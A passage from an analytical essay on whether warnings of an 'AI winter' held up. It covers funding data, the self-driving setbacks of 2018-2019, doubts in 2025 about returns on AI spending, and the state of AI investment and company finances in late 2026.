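Expectations and fears about AI did not stay low, as they should have if official restraint was preventing another winter. Corporate investment in 2021 was 14 times as high as in 2015, so the Lords committee's caution had not restrained investors. The public had been forming its own expectations of general AI, and it has since become more worried. Governments then began to address the subject directly. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI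 systems could cause catastrophic harm. Investment rose in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, although on the same theory the end of official restraint should have made a winter more likely.

The defender can still say that things would have gone worse with wilder advice. Funding figures can't refute this claim, but they don't support it either. Because it fits every possible outcome, it is a poor guide to what officials should write.

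Official advice also had little direct influence over AI funding. From 2013 to 2024, American public grants and contracts for AI came to $20.4 billion, while private investors put about $471 billion into American AI companies, or $23 for every public dollar. Even by NITRD's broader count, public funding in 2024 was $3.9 billion, less than 4 per cent of that year's private investment in the United States. The balance is different in China, where state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, but the warnings in British and American advice were about funding in those two countries. Since companies took over most of the work on AI, no research agency has had the power over the field that ARPA had in the 1970s.

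Governments can still affect private investment through law. A limit on the size of training runs or a ban on exporting chips would matter far more to investors than the loss of a grant programme. Public money also pays for doctoral students and for basic research that companies neglect, so losing $1 billion in grants might harm science more than losing $1 billion in venture capital. Advisers who wanted to protect the field therefore had reason to worry about regulation and basic research. They had much less reason to think a paragraph on superintelligence could frighten away the investors who provided most of its money.

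### Self-driving cars, 2018 and 2019

The next warnings of an AI winter concerned self-driving cars. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later Filip Piekniewski, a machine vision researcher, published an essay called "AI Winter Is Well On Its Way". He cited the crash and Tesla's failure to make the autonomous drive across the United States that it had promised. In April 2019 the head of Ford said the industry had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive, and that July Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, postponed the driverless taxi service it had planned for that year.

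The sceptics were right about self-driving cars for several years. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. These cases fit the disappointment argument, since companies made specific promises, missed their dates and lost investors.

The setback in self-driving cars did not spread to the rest of AI, and neither had the failure of machine translation in 1966. Corporate investment in AI grew by 30 per cent in 2019 and more than doubled in 2020. Self-driving cars have since recovered. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, and private investors put about $7.9 billion into autonomous vehicles in 2025.

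### Returns on AI spending, 2025

By 2025 sceptics were asking whether AI could ever earn back what companies were spending on it. That summer a report from an MIT project said 95 per cent of the organisations it had studied were getting no return from generative AI. Its evidence was mainly interviews, a small survey and public announcements, and many of the organisations had only just begun using it. Altman said investors as a whole were overexcited, and in October the Bank of England warned of a possible sharp fall in the value of AI companies. Stuart Russell also feared a collapse in investment.

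The people who gave warnings in 2025 were worried that customers would not pay enough. None of them suggested that talk of extinction would drive investors away, so their warnings, like those of 2018 and 2019, are examples of the disappointment argument.

Concern about returns was reasonable even if AI proved useful, because investors can lose money on an invention that benefits its users. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, far more than companies earned from it in the United States, because most people used it for free or nearly free.

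So far, investors have not acted on these doubts. Corporate investment more than doubled in 2025, to $582 billion, and the large cloud companies' annual spending on data centres and other equipment has more than doubled since ChatGPT was released. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* cites a projection that worldwide spending on AI, a much broader total, would rise from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026.

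### Late 2026

AI has continued to improve quickly, and a single system can now write software, translate, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Organisations have also adopted it quickly. In a McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation used AI for at least one business function in 2025, up from 78 per cent a year earlier.

Because of this progress, the judgements about AI's capabilities behind the official advice of 2016 to 2018 are out of date. The Lords committee and JASON had seen little or slow progress towards general AI, and the White House had thought it decades away. The White House could still be right about the date, since it may be many years before machines match people at everything. But a committee can no longer cite a lack of progress as a reason to set general AI aside.

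The federal group that coordinates AI research is now called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group, according to NITRD. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the group studies superintelligence as defined earlier. But it suggests that officials no longer worry that using the term will reduce support for AI.

The companies' finances are less secure than their technology. They have made commitments that depend on revenue growing very fast for years. Stanford HAI cites estimates that in early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $19 billion. But OpenAI has signed a five-year contract with Oracle for $300 billion of computing from 2027, an average of $60 billion a year, and it reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. If investors lost confidence, a company in that position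 might have to abandon some of its plans.

A fall in share prices would not by itself be an AI winter. On 27 January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed it could build a strong model cheaply. Shareholders now expected lower profits from Nvidia, but DeepSeek's success was itself an advance in AI. Research continued as before, and in July Nvidia became the first public company worth $4 trillion.

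A longer crash could do real damage, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors to pay for research. Google and Microsoft can pay from the profits of other businesses, and universities depend more on public grants. A general winter would require most of these sources to shrink together and interest to fall with them. The signs would be laboratories closing, students choosing other subjects and companies abandoning AI tools they already use. Nothing comparable to the slump of the late 1980s has happened since the warnings began in about 2009.
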